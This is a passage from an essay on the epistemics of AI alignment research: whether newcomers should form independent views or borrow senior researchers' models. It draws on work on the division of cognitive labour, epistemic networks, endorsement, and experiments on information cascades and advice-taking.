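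Wright instead values autonomy because a group that can criticize a claim from many viewpoints is less likely to accept it by mistake. Experts who simply go along with others waste their own viewpoints. They can still discuss a claim and remain autonomous. In his example, Jill explains her reasoning to Iris and convinces her. Iris is still autonomous as long as she examined the reasoning herself and didn't accept the claim on Jill's word.

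This seems a better guide for alignment than the proof. It also means that deciding separately isn't enough. Ten people who have the same degree and took the same introductory course may each think hard alone and all miss the same flaw. Wright therefore also wants groups to include people with different relevant skills and knowledge.

Dellsén limits his conclusion in later work. He thinks autonomy is valuable only in people whom others might consult on the question, and that it mainly benefits those who rely on the experts. In alignment, the people others might consult include anyone who answers a survey of the field, however junior, because they are giving the public an expert opinion.

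### Why ten people shouldn't all use the best method

Agreement can cause trouble for a field even when the evidence supports the shared view. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a day in 1787 when the phlogiston theory has a 0.51 degree of support and Lavoisier's new chemistry has 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses these numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston until they hear the result, then all abandon it. Each is being reasonable, but anyone directing the whole profession would have kept some people on each theory throughout.

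His example is a very important molecule whose structure chemists want to find, either with X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. The chemists all agree that X-rays give any individual the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure.

To put numbers on this, suppose ten researchers can work on two independent methods. If n people work on a method, it succeeds with probability

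ceiling × (1 − 0.5ⁿ),

where the ceiling is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse one. The first person on a method takes it halfway to its ceiling, the next covers half of what is left, and so on. (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that both methods can't succeed. Here they can.)

| On the better method | On the worse method | Better method succeeds | Worse method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
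|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 59.9% | 15.0% | 65.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 70.3% |

Splitting the ten people six to four is best, at about 71%. When all ten use the better method, the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add six points by switching to the method no one is using.

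Spreading researchers across methods isn't always best, though. Kitcher also considers methods that make almost no progress until enough people work on them. If each method needs all ten researchers to reach its ceiling, five researchers reach only half of it under his formula for such cases. An even split then succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for putting everyone on the better method. A small field whose problems need large teams may do well to concentrate its researchers.

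The ten can split between the methods without any of them believing that the worse one is better. Suppose they all know the ceilings, but each wants the credit, and everyone on a method that succeeds has an equal chance of getting it. Some will prefer the less crowded method. With seven on one and three on the other, nobody gains by switching, and the group's chance of success is 70.2%, almost the best possible. Kitcher's point is that people who want credit can end up divided between methods in a way that helps the group, even though people who cared only about the truth didn't.

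He even argues that obedience can be useful. When a method needs a critical mass of researchers, one person who leaves the popular approach to try it achieves nothing. A laboratory director who changes her mind brings her graduate students with her, so some "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every contributor to a project needs an independent view of it.

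### Agreeing too early

A community can also settle on the wrong answer by sharing its results too widely. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed this with computer simulations of situations such as doctors choosing between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know the new one is better, and think it may work only 49.9% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment looks better, then updates on the results, including those of any doctors they are in touch with. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, nobody learns more about the new one and the mistake becomes permanent.

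When all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky batch can lead them all to give up on the new treatment at once. When they stand in a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours, a few usually keep trying the treatment long enough to correct the error. Doctors in the ring take longer to reach a conclusion, but it is more often the right one.

Something similar probably delayed the cure for stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer studied biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. Most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958 anyway, apparently with great success, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall received the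 Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering that the bacterium is the main cause of ulcers.

The benefit Zollman found from limiting communication depends on his numbers, so it may not mean that alignment researchers should talk to each other less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested this dependence in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. It also shrank with more doctors or more data per round. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

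Less communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, data are thin and the options are hard to tell apart. The choice between alignment agendas seems to fit that description. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by hiding some of it. They would prefer that researchers keep testing options that have fallen out of favour, or require more evidence before treating a question as settled. The finding they consider robust, from Zollman's 2010 follow-up, is that a community needs a variety of opinions for a while. Zollman found that either stubborn researchers or poor communication can provide this variety, but when he combined the two, his simulated researchers often failed to agree at all.

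The doctors in Zollman's model never defer to anyone. They share raw results and reason about them correctly, but they can still settle on the worse treatment because they all prescribe whichever one currently looks best. Someone who kept prescribing the unpopular treatment, whether out of conviction or because a hospital paid for it, would prevent this.

### Stubborn people in good company

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis* (2011), ask whether good habits for a lone scientist are also good habits for a community. Their thesis is that rational individuals may form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. They count a way of learning as successful if the chance of choosing the best option approaches certainty over time.

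In one of their examples, a psychologist is choosing between theories of how people form concepts. She usually tests whichever theory has done best so far, but in the nth round she tests one at random with a probability of about 1/n. This probability shrinks slowly enough that she never stops experimenting for good, and working alone she eventually finds the best theory. If she has two colleagues who share their results, she sees three times as much evidence, so she reasonably experiments less, with probability 1/n³. She should then expect to run only about 1.2 random tests over an endless career. If her colleagues do the same, all three may settle on a bad theory and never leave it.

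Another type of learner has a favourite theory, which she tests now and then. The rest of the time, she tests whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she may never try the best theory. But in a community where every theory is somebody's favourite and people share results with their neighbours, the best theory always gets a fair test, and everyone eventually adopts it.

This is encouraging for anyone attached to an unfashionable agenda, but it comes with conditions. The result doesn't protect a theory that is nobody's favourite. The stubborn researchers also have to publish their results and give way to strong evidence. The theorems concern what happens eventually and put no limit on how long that takes, but alignment researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years can't wait indefinitely. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if every member of a group has a method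 that would succeed in any group, the group will succeed too, so individual good sense and collective success don't always conflict.

### Varied work without varied belief

Kitcher's researchers, Zollman's doctors and the psychologists with their favourite theories all benefit from variety in what people do. One objection is that a field can have this variety without asking anyone to form an independent model of AI risk. A funder who wants Kitcher's split can pay six people to work on one method and four to work on the other. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can help bring about a good division of labour, so it needn't be left to an invisible hand. Newcomers can also spread out by deferring to different people. If six trust Alice and four trust a colleague who disagrees with her, the field gets the same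 split without anyone spending months working out their own view.

The reply is strong, partly because the split protects the field even against the funder's own mistakes. Suppose the method she thinks is worse actually has the higher maximum chance of success. With six people on her favourite and four on the other, there is still a 69% chance that something works, compared with 30% if all ten work on her favourite. She has little need to know which method is better, as long as the better one is on her list and has a few people working on it.

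But she does need a list of methods, and those methods may share an assumption. Suppose both work only if dangerous plans leave a readable trace inside a network, and there is a 30% chance that they don't. The best split then succeeds only about 49% of the time (0.7 × 70.6%), and rearranging the ten people can't improve on that. Someone has to doubt the assumption, and people who each defer to a different senior researcher will do so only if one of the seniors does.

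Varied deference is also less stable than a funder's plan. If newcomers choose their mentor partly by reputation, as Benson-Tilsen expects, most will end up with the same one. Such deference works only if the senior researchers already disagree, so they, at least, must have thought for themselves.

A funder also can't get evidence about whether her plan is good by assigning work. If she asks ten grantees which agenda is most promising and each repeats their mentor's view, she learns only what the mentors think. Ten people who reached their views separately could tell her something she didn't know, even if they all worked on the same project.

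The argument for varied work gives people a reason to take up neglected agendas, whatever they believe. Only the arguments about cascades, agreement and shared assumptions give them a reason to form their own views, and even then not everyone needs to. If people judge separately and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 21 people is right 97% of the time, so adding another 80 helps very little. A field with a few dozen people who judge separately, from different backgrounds, would get most of the benefit.

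### Who should defer

This suggests that how much someone should defer depends on their job. A reader of *Dangers of deference* replied to Benson-Tilsen that people who hope to make progress at the frontier should be especially wary of deferring on the topics they plan to specialise in, and perhaps on a wide range of topics early in their careers.

Others in the effective altruism movement have taken the idea further. Someone who hands out money needs accurate beliefs more than original ones, so she should defer to people who probably know better. Someone looking for new approaches can be wrong about most things if he is right about something everyone else has missed, so he gains little from sharing their opinions. Forecasters also need accuracy, but because other people build on their numbers, they must show how much of each one reflects their own judgment. Most people do more than one of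 these jobs, and it may be hard to keep an independent impression separate from an all-things-considered view for years.

The jobs also interfere with one another. A funder who defers a lot to others probably makes better grants, but her grants then add little new evidence that the agendas she supports are promising. A newcomer deciding what to work on sees only which agendas were funded, not how much the funder relied on other people's views.

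## The case for borrowing a senior researcher's model and starting work

A newcomer's independent view of AI risk can help the field and still be wrong. If she disagrees with people who have thought about alignment for ten years, she is probably the one who is wrong. She also does no research during the months she spends forming her view. She could instead borrow a senior researcher's model, start work, and let understanding come later.

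### Who is more likely to be right

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes the argument from accuracy about as far as it can go. Lewis thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard each other's arguments, and Adam is 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would average the two and say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already takes into account his argument about the leaves, even if he finds that argument decisive. If he averages the two numbers and then raises the result because of the leaves, he counts the same evidence twice.

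If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Lewis compares a layperson's judgment alongside experts' judgments to a sundial next to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing from the sundial.

A newcomer might object to deferring to senior alignment researchers because they all know one another and earn their living from the problem. Lewis would ask her, "How are you better?" She probably reads the same forum and hopes for the same jobs, and they still know more than she does. If she thinks she has a decisive new argument, he suggests that she predict how the experts would react to it, then show it to them to check her prediction.

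Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary people and public controversies. He argues that someone who can use only one of two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, should use the better one, even if the worse one is their own eyes. He would therefore have people believe experts who agree and suspend judgment where the experts disagree, since those with every advantage have failed to settle the question.

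He also raises a puzzle for professors who tell students to think for themselves. A student tells his professor that he has thoroughly studied a disputed question in ethics and reached a conclusion. The professor wouldn't adopt it on his word. But the student knows as much as the professor about how often students get such questions right, so it's hard to see why he should trust his conclusion any more than the professor does.

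These are good arguments against a newcomer being confident in her own view, but much weaker arguments for adopting her mentor's. Alignment researchers disagree about which agendas are worth pursuing, and in that situation Lewis and Huemer both recommend having little confidence in any answer.

It's also unclear who the experts are. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies to Huemer that trusting authorities reasonably already involves critical thinking. A newcomer to alignment has to do some of that thinking before she can defer to anyone, since machine-learning professors and alignment researchers might give her quite different answers. Lewis gives a similar example from the early 1940s, when specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted one.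 He also notes that most philosophers of religion believe in God, but discounts this because believers are more likely to enter that field. People who already fear AI are presumably more likely to enter alignment, too. Lewis admits that sorting out such problems starts to look like studying the subject itself.

Huemer considers the objection that students need to practice critical thinking to become the next generation of academics. He answers that few of them will become academics, and that a later benefit wouldn't make their present beliefs more reasonable. His first answer doesn't apply to people training to be alignment researchers, but his second does. Practice may make newcomers better researchers in five years without making their current opinions more likely to be true.

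Lewis accepts that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. He wants people to investigate, argue for what they find and still admit that they are probably wrong. His example is the economist Scott Sumner, who sees himself as a "worker ant" using his own theories to move his profession towards the truth, but thinks anyone made dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

### What understanding adds

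The usual reply is that a true belief taken on trust lacks something valuable. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that moral understanding differs from moral knowledge because it consists of abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one and drawing further conclusions. In alignment, a newcomer might correctly believe, because a mentor said so, that robustness matters. A newcomer who can say whether it would still matter for a system that only answers questions has something very close to her own model.

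In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. If research is similar, a person could explain an agenda fluently and still lack whatever comes from watching its experiments fail, which would be a reason to start work early.

In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) agrees that laypeople are much more likely to reach the truth by accepting expert testimony than by investigating for themselves, but he thinks that investigating often leaves them with a better understanding. He recommends exploring a question without expecting to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals. A newcomer could examine her mentor's threat model this way, without concluding that every step that fails to convince her is wrong. But Levy's advice is for laypeople, and a researcher will sometimes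 have to decide that the experts are wrong, so it suits her better early in her career than later.

### Ten researchers with ten views

Nanda argues that a newcomer can have low confidence in every agenda and still commit to one. Suppose the world has ten good AI safety researchers, all of whom believe different things. She should give each view a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks she will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random, adopts that person's views completely and works on that agenda. He thinks this is the better bet even if only one of the ten is correct.

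Nanda doesn't do the arithmetic, and the result depends on an assumption he doesn't state. Suppose the newcomer has 24 months, exactly one of the ten views is right, and only work based on that view is useful. Committing to one view gives her a 10% chance of 24 useful months, or 2.4 on average. If she divides her time equally among the views, she is certain to get 2.4 useful months, so the two plans are equally good.

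Committing wins because a view takes time to learn. If she needs some months to learn each one before she can do anything useful, the averages change:

| Months needed to learn a view | Useful months if she commits to one | Useful months if she divides her time among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0 |

Nanda's argument gets stronger the longer a view takes to learn. If each view takes six months, a newcomer who tries to give them all a fair hearing never gets to useful work.

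If only one of ten researchers has the right model, a newcomer who borrows one at random has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. But if ten newcomers each pick at random, the chance that at least one picks the right model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% if they all follow the most admired researcher.

The example also understates how much real views overlap. A tool for detecting hidden goals might be useful on four of the ten views, and a newcomer who built it would then have a 40% chance of doing something worthwhile instead of 10%. If she chose one view and forgot the other nine, she could easily miss such a project. Nanda himself didn't choose at random. He joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah because the subject excited him and it seemed the best bet, though he wasn't sure.

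### Commitment without belief

In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that good scientists often do something like fully adopting a view they give a 10% chance of being true. He imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to one another. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but few people are working on the other one, so she takes it up. She plans her experiments around it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it's true. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it, so she isn't deceiving herself.

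Fleisher calls her attitude "endorsement". A person who endorses a theory reasons from it, defends it, builds a research programme on it and sticks with it despite a good deal of contrary evidence. She can endorse it even if she thinks it's probably false, as long as she doesn't know that it is. She should base her beliefs only on evidence of what's true, but in deciding what to endorse she can also consider what would help the inquiry as a whole, such as the shortage of people working on the signalling theory.

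Fleisher doesn't count every advantage of a theory as a reason to choose it. If Ellie chose one because the laboratory was near a good sandwich shop, she might think better on a full stomach, but her field's standards don't recognise that as a reason. He would give heavy weight to how much one more researcher would raise a theory's chance of success. He also wants a theory to become more valuable to a researcher once she has committed to it, so that she doesn't abandon a costly project at the first bad result.

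Elizabeth Jackson calls this attitude spineless, since a philosopher can assert a theory in a lecture and admit over drinks that he is only 40% confident of it. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that intellectual courage sometimes means standing by a view one can't honestly believe. He denies that this is insincere, because listeners in a research debate should expect an argument for a controversial theory rather than expect to adopt it on the speaker's word. The standard is higher when a researcher reports experimental results, because she is asking to be believed. Buckwalter argues more strictly in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* that researchers should believe certain claims they publish, and that this benefits research despite the drawbacks.

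In alignment, the danger is that other people may mistake a researcher's endorsement of an idea for belief in it. Fleisher says a person should go back to her actual beliefs when she places bets, builds things or advises on policy. An alignment researcher may do two of these in the same week. If she has spent a year arguing that a monitor will catch bad generalization, but gives it a 10% chance of doing so, she needs to remember that number when a company asks her whether it's safe to rely on the monitor.

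Endorsement can also help Lewis with a problem. He admits that most epistemologists reject modesty as strong as his, so modest people should apparently defer to them and give up their modesty. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule, which he concedes is inelegant. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* suggests that people who hold such views can endorse them without believing them.

### How much this concedes to Shah

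Nanda's example shows that a newcomer can start work without inventing a model herself or thinking it's probably true, but not that she can do without a detailed one. Someone who adopts a researcher's views "fully" needs the whole model, and so does anyone who endorses a theory in Fleisher's sense, because she has to defend it and design experiments with it. Bob couldn't do either, because he got only one word from Alice.

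Shah's argument hardly requires a borrower to believe the model, since Bob would be more likely to make progress if he learned Alice's reasons thoroughly, whether or not he believed them. A borrowed model also becomes the borrower's own once she can explain, question and extend it without appealing to who believes it, which she can do even if she gives it a 10% chance of being right.

Nanda and Shah disagreed about how well someone can understand a view without being able to evaluate it. Shah found it hard to imagine someone who could use a view to make new predictions but couldn't evaluate it. Nanda gave the example of the belief that AGI will arrive soon. He could see how it followed if larger models kept improving at the usual rate, but he didn't know why people expected that to continue, and was comfortable leaving that step to them. Shah answered that the step Nanda couldn't evaluate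 was the part he didn't understand. He added that the difference was mostly one of wording, though it matters to someone who borrows a mentor's model, because if she never examines a step she has taken on trust, she won't notice when it stops being true.

Fleisher's theory doesn't justify all deference, either. He thinks a field would lose creativity if all its researchers, even the novices, followed the best experts. Ellie understood both theories and chose the unpopular one. A newcomer who adopts her mentor's view because it's the only one she has heard hasn't made that kind of choice, even if her daily work looks the same.

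### Learning a model on the job

Nanda thinks the point of a research mentor is to lend the newcomer a way of thinking. At first, the mentor makes most of a project's many small decisions, such as which odd result to chase and when to give up on an experiment. The newcomer asks the reasons for these decisions and gradually gets better at predicting them, until she can make them herself and begin adding her own ideas. Nanda compares this to supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples that come with the right answers. He says ready access to Olah made him a far more effective interpretability researcher.

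His main technique is to summarise a researcher's view in his own words and ask what he has got wrong, because people find it easier to correct a mistake than to explain everything from the beginning. Paraphrasing also exposes gaps in his understanding, since it's awkward to say aloud something one hasn't grasped. He recommends asking about cruxes, the claims that would lead a person to work on something else if they were false. Some researchers turn out to have chosen their topic because they enjoy it, which isn't a judgment about its importance.

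Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, also puts mentorship first. He calls the field mentorship-constrained and tells people with little research experience to find the best mentor they can. He wants them to start running experiments soon, on problems that give quick feedback. He thinks first-year university mathematics is enough to begin, and that they can pick up many of alignment's basic concepts along the way. He warns junior researchers against planning purely conceptual work, which he thinks they should assume is useless until it leads to code or a proof. His main exception is threat modelling, though he finds most of that too vague as well.

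Ngo also says that most of the best mentors don't yet work on alignment, so a newcomer may do better with one outside the field. Such a mentor can teach her to design experiments and recognise a misleading result, but may have no model of AI risk to share. Even an alignment mentor may talk about little except the current project. Apprenticeship reliably teaches a domain model but may not teach a model of AI risk.

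Shah makes nearly this objection. He agrees that anyone who works on a topic naturally develops a view of it, but says that the safety work he did during his months of reading, thinking and discussion was mostly irrelevant to his view of AI risk as a whole. Researchers can practice interpretability by running experiments, but nobody can experiment on an AGI that doesn't exist yet, so he thinks the way to practice on the larger question is to think about it.

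Nanda, by contrast, did three internships in a row, at two academic institutes and DeepMind, and asked researchers everywhere how their work was supposed to matter. One at OpenAI said he had started without clear views and formed them gradually just by working in the field. Nanda finds it exhausting to shut himself away for long, and he allowed that his advice might not suit people like Shah. Two successful researchers' accounts of what worked for them can't settle which method is better for most people. But both spent a lot of time asking other people about the larger question, so a newcomer who only runs experiments is following neither example.

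### What the attempt can cost

Nanda thought the advice to form an inside view meant that, before he graduated, he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and then which research direction was best. Intelligent people had studied the question for years and still disagreed, so the task seemed impossible, and he began to avoid the subject. He had a comfortable alternative in quantitative finance, but he stayed in the field because he realised he could try safety research for a year and still go into finance afterwards.

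Shah, who often encourages people to build their own models, asked Nanda what fraction of those who try have problems like this. Nanda guessed maybe 40%, but said he wasn't sure and that the people who contact him about it aren't a representative sample.

The data scientist Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes a longer struggle in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She had a master's degree in computer science, worked in machine learning and helped run the effective altruism group in Finland. For several years, she avoided the question by telling herself that she didn't know enough about AI risk, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it. In 2021 she read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made her take the danger less seriously. She then read another book, which she liked much better, and took an online course, where she asked participants who already had a background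 in machine learning what had convinced them. The three who replied all named *Superintelligence*.

During the course, she noticed that she felt relieved after each discussion because nobody had found her out. She had developed an "AI safety compatible" version of herself that used the right slang and spoke of what "we" should work on. New arguments changed that version's opinions but not her own. She was also afraid that if AI risk turned out to be unimportant, she might have to leave a movement she loved. She ended the essay without a view.

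Hyvärinen's story supports the case for apprenticeship in one respect, because she was trying to form a view mostly from books and friends, with little contact with anyone who worked on alignment. But borrowing a view didn't help her either. Ellie can keep arguing for the signalling theory because she knows what she really thinks, while Hyvärinen found that speaking like a believer made it harder to reach her own intuitions. Her effort did help others. After she complained that the course described an AI system as deceiving people when they had merely misjudged its behaviour, the course's designer rewrote the passage.

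Nanda's remedy is to limit the time spent on strategy and forming views. He suggests that researchers give it perhaps 10% of their time over the long run, and more when they face a big decision such as choosing a career. He wouldn't give more than 5% of his effort to thinking independently for the community's sake. In a 40-hour week, that comes to four hours and two hours. He offers no data for either number. At four hours a week, three months of full-time thinking like Shah's would take two and a half years. Nanda would probably accept that, since a doctorate takes several years to give someone a good understanding of one narrow topic, and he considers AI risk a harder question than most thesis topics.

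### How to borrow well

A newcomer who borrows a model has to decide whose to borrow, and Nanda's test is whether that person would find out if they were wrong. He is reluctant to disagree with mathematicians about algebraic geometry, because a bad proof eventually fails, and much more willing to disagree with moral philosophers. He would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about theorems but not about how to teach them, since the professor has probably never compared teaching methods.

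By this test, a newcomer can safely borrow a good deal from an interpretability researcher about probes, but should be more careful about the same researcher's views on extinction. Lewis's atomic clock analogy may not hold there, because the researcher's judgment could also be unreliable, though perhaps less so than the newcomer's.

*Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. Few newcomers would go that far. One might use her mentor's opinions to choose her next experiment but not to decide whether to stay in the field, and it helps to know in advance which decisions she would make that way.

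Benson-Tilsen warns about deference, but he has also written a guide to doing it, *Tools for deferring gracefully*. He advises people to notice when they are deferring and to say so. He thinks deferring openly is respectable, because investigating everything would take too much effort, and that pretending to have investigated is the least respectable course. If someone challenges a newcomer on her mentor's threat model, she can say that she hasn't examined it closely, give her reasons for trusting him, and refer the critic to him. She can also say what would make her stop trusting him, such as a run of confident predictions that failed. Benson-Tilsen calls this giving someone stewardship of her judgments instead of authority over them, and she can go back to judging for herself at any time.

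He also asks people to keep their own contribution separate from what they have borrowed. In Lewis's tree example, suppose Beatrice averages her 40% with Adam's 80% and tells people only the resulting 60%. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%. The average of the three original estimates is about 53%. Charlie's figure gives Adam's opinion one and a half times its proper weight, even though everyone reported honestly. If Beatrice had also reported her own 40%, Charlie could have averaged the original estimates.

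These habits are apparently hard to teach. Benson-Tilsen has mentored many newcomers, and he often saw them ask established people at workshops what was important and what they should work on. He tried to get them to see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but says he never really worked out how to do that.

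## Whether people defer too much or too little

Benson-Tilsen's experience with newcomers is fairly typical of the evidence that people entering alignment defer too much. Most of this evidence comes from mentors, who meet the newcomers who want to be told what to think and seldom hear from the ones who ignore everybody. Psychologists and economists have used puzzles with known answers to study whether people defer too much or too little. Their subjects mostly gave other people's opinions too little weight, with an important exception.

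### Guessing in turn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person privately saw one draw from the urn, heard all the earlier guesses, and then announced their own. The third person could therefore be in Cara's position, with two earlier guesses against her own draw. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

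Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, suspected that people were reaching the right guesses for the wrong reasons. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct reasoning from all the evidence. The two rules often lead to the same guess because a person's own signal usually agrees with the crowd, so an experimenter can see many apparent cascades among people who pay little attention to each other's guesses.

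Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type. For each situation, he estimated from the data whether people would have won more often by following others or by trusting their own signal. When following others was better, players usually failed to do it. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2:1, although she would have won more often by switching whenever the odds were above 1:1.

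This probably overstates the problem. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the signals players happened to receive, though the players knew the true figures. They repeated the analysis with the true figures on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from the experiments he had used. In their analysis, players switched when their own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, instead of 68%, which lowers the odds against their own signal to about 1.6:1. Players followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and trusted their own signal 92% of the time when that was the right choice.

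The mistakes were also fairly cheap. In situations where following others was best, players still earned 87% of what they could have. Suppose following others wins 60% of the time, and a player does it on 60% of occasions. She wins

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time, which is 87% of the best she could do. In a close call, the wrong choice is nearly as good as the right one. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also ran a single large experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own signal had nearly disappeared.

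Newcomers to alignment, like late players in these games, arrive after many people have publicly made their choices. Weizsäcker's web appendix reports separately on rounds in which everyone so far had made the same choice. In those rounds, early players mostly stuck to their own signals, but later players learned fairly quickly to follow the others. A newcomer who thinks the whole field agrees may therefore be more willing to defer than the averages suggest.

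### Moving a quarter of the way

Other experiments use numbers. A person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and can then revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them a bonus for accuracy. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. In his illustration, a student guesses 1905 and then learns that an adviser said 1830. If she changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser's date, so her weight of advice is 0.27. That was also the average weight in the study, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The canal opened in 1869, so this student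 would have come much closer by averaging the two dates.

Averaging the advice with their own answer was generally a good policy for the students, since the advice was drawn at random from earlier students' answers and was typically about as good as their own. The advice made them more accurate, but less than it could have. Students who knew more discounted it more heavily, and students gave less weight to advice that was further from their first answer. This second tendency is a problem for a newcomer whose mentor holds a surprising view, because she will be most inclined to dismiss him both when he has the most to teach her and when he is badly wrong.

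Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had found the same tendency earlier, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They measured the weight participants gave to advice in three studies and how much participants would pay for it in a fourth. Participants distinguished good advice from poor but discounted both. They formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

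*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a much larger body of research, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, sex and how individualistic the culture was made no difference.

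Whether a 48% weight is too little depends on how good the adviser is. If the adviser's errors are unrelated to one's own, the best weight is 80% when the adviser's typical error is half one's own, and 20% when it is twice one's own. So someone who behaves like the average participant may give an expert too little weight and a poor adviser too much. For a newcomer, working out which advisers are good could matter more than deciding how independent to be.

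People also take too little account of how many others disagree with them. According to Yaniv (2012), they give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally good at judging, two other opinions should get two thirds of the weight combined, and eight should get eight ninths.

Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. Shah and Benson-Tilsen raise the same problem when they complain that people who borrow a conclusion can't see the reasons behind it. But Bob would be wrong to act as if Alice had no reasons just because he can't see them.

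Ignorance about the adviser doesn't fully explain the discounting either. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, and in the second experiment they also got a description of how accurate they and each adviser were. They adjusted to the different advisers, which mostly improved their performance, but they still gave their own judgment too much weight. They fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when the adviser was good.

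Newcomers to alignment may discount advice less than students guessing dates do. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting to people's confidence in their first answer and their lack of trust in the adviser. Someone who has just discovered AI risk through a senior researcher's writing probably has little confidence in their own answer and trusts the researcher a lot.

### When people follow a crowd too far

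*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) is the exception to the general pattern. Seven people guessed in turn and in public, each with a private signal that was right 67% of the time. Eight others watched them and made guesses that nobody else saw. The watchers' signals were right 57%, 67%, or 86% of the time.

Watchers with weak signals trusted themselves too much, as in the earlier experiments. When a single public guess contradicted their weak signal, they followed the guess only slightly more than half the time, even though the case for following it was 1.75 times as strong as the case for sticking with the signal.

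Watchers with strong signals made the opposite mistake. Once the public guesses against them outnumbered those agreeing with them by at least four, the average watcher joined the majority, although she should never have done so. This mistake left these watchers worse off than if they had not seen anyone else's guesses.

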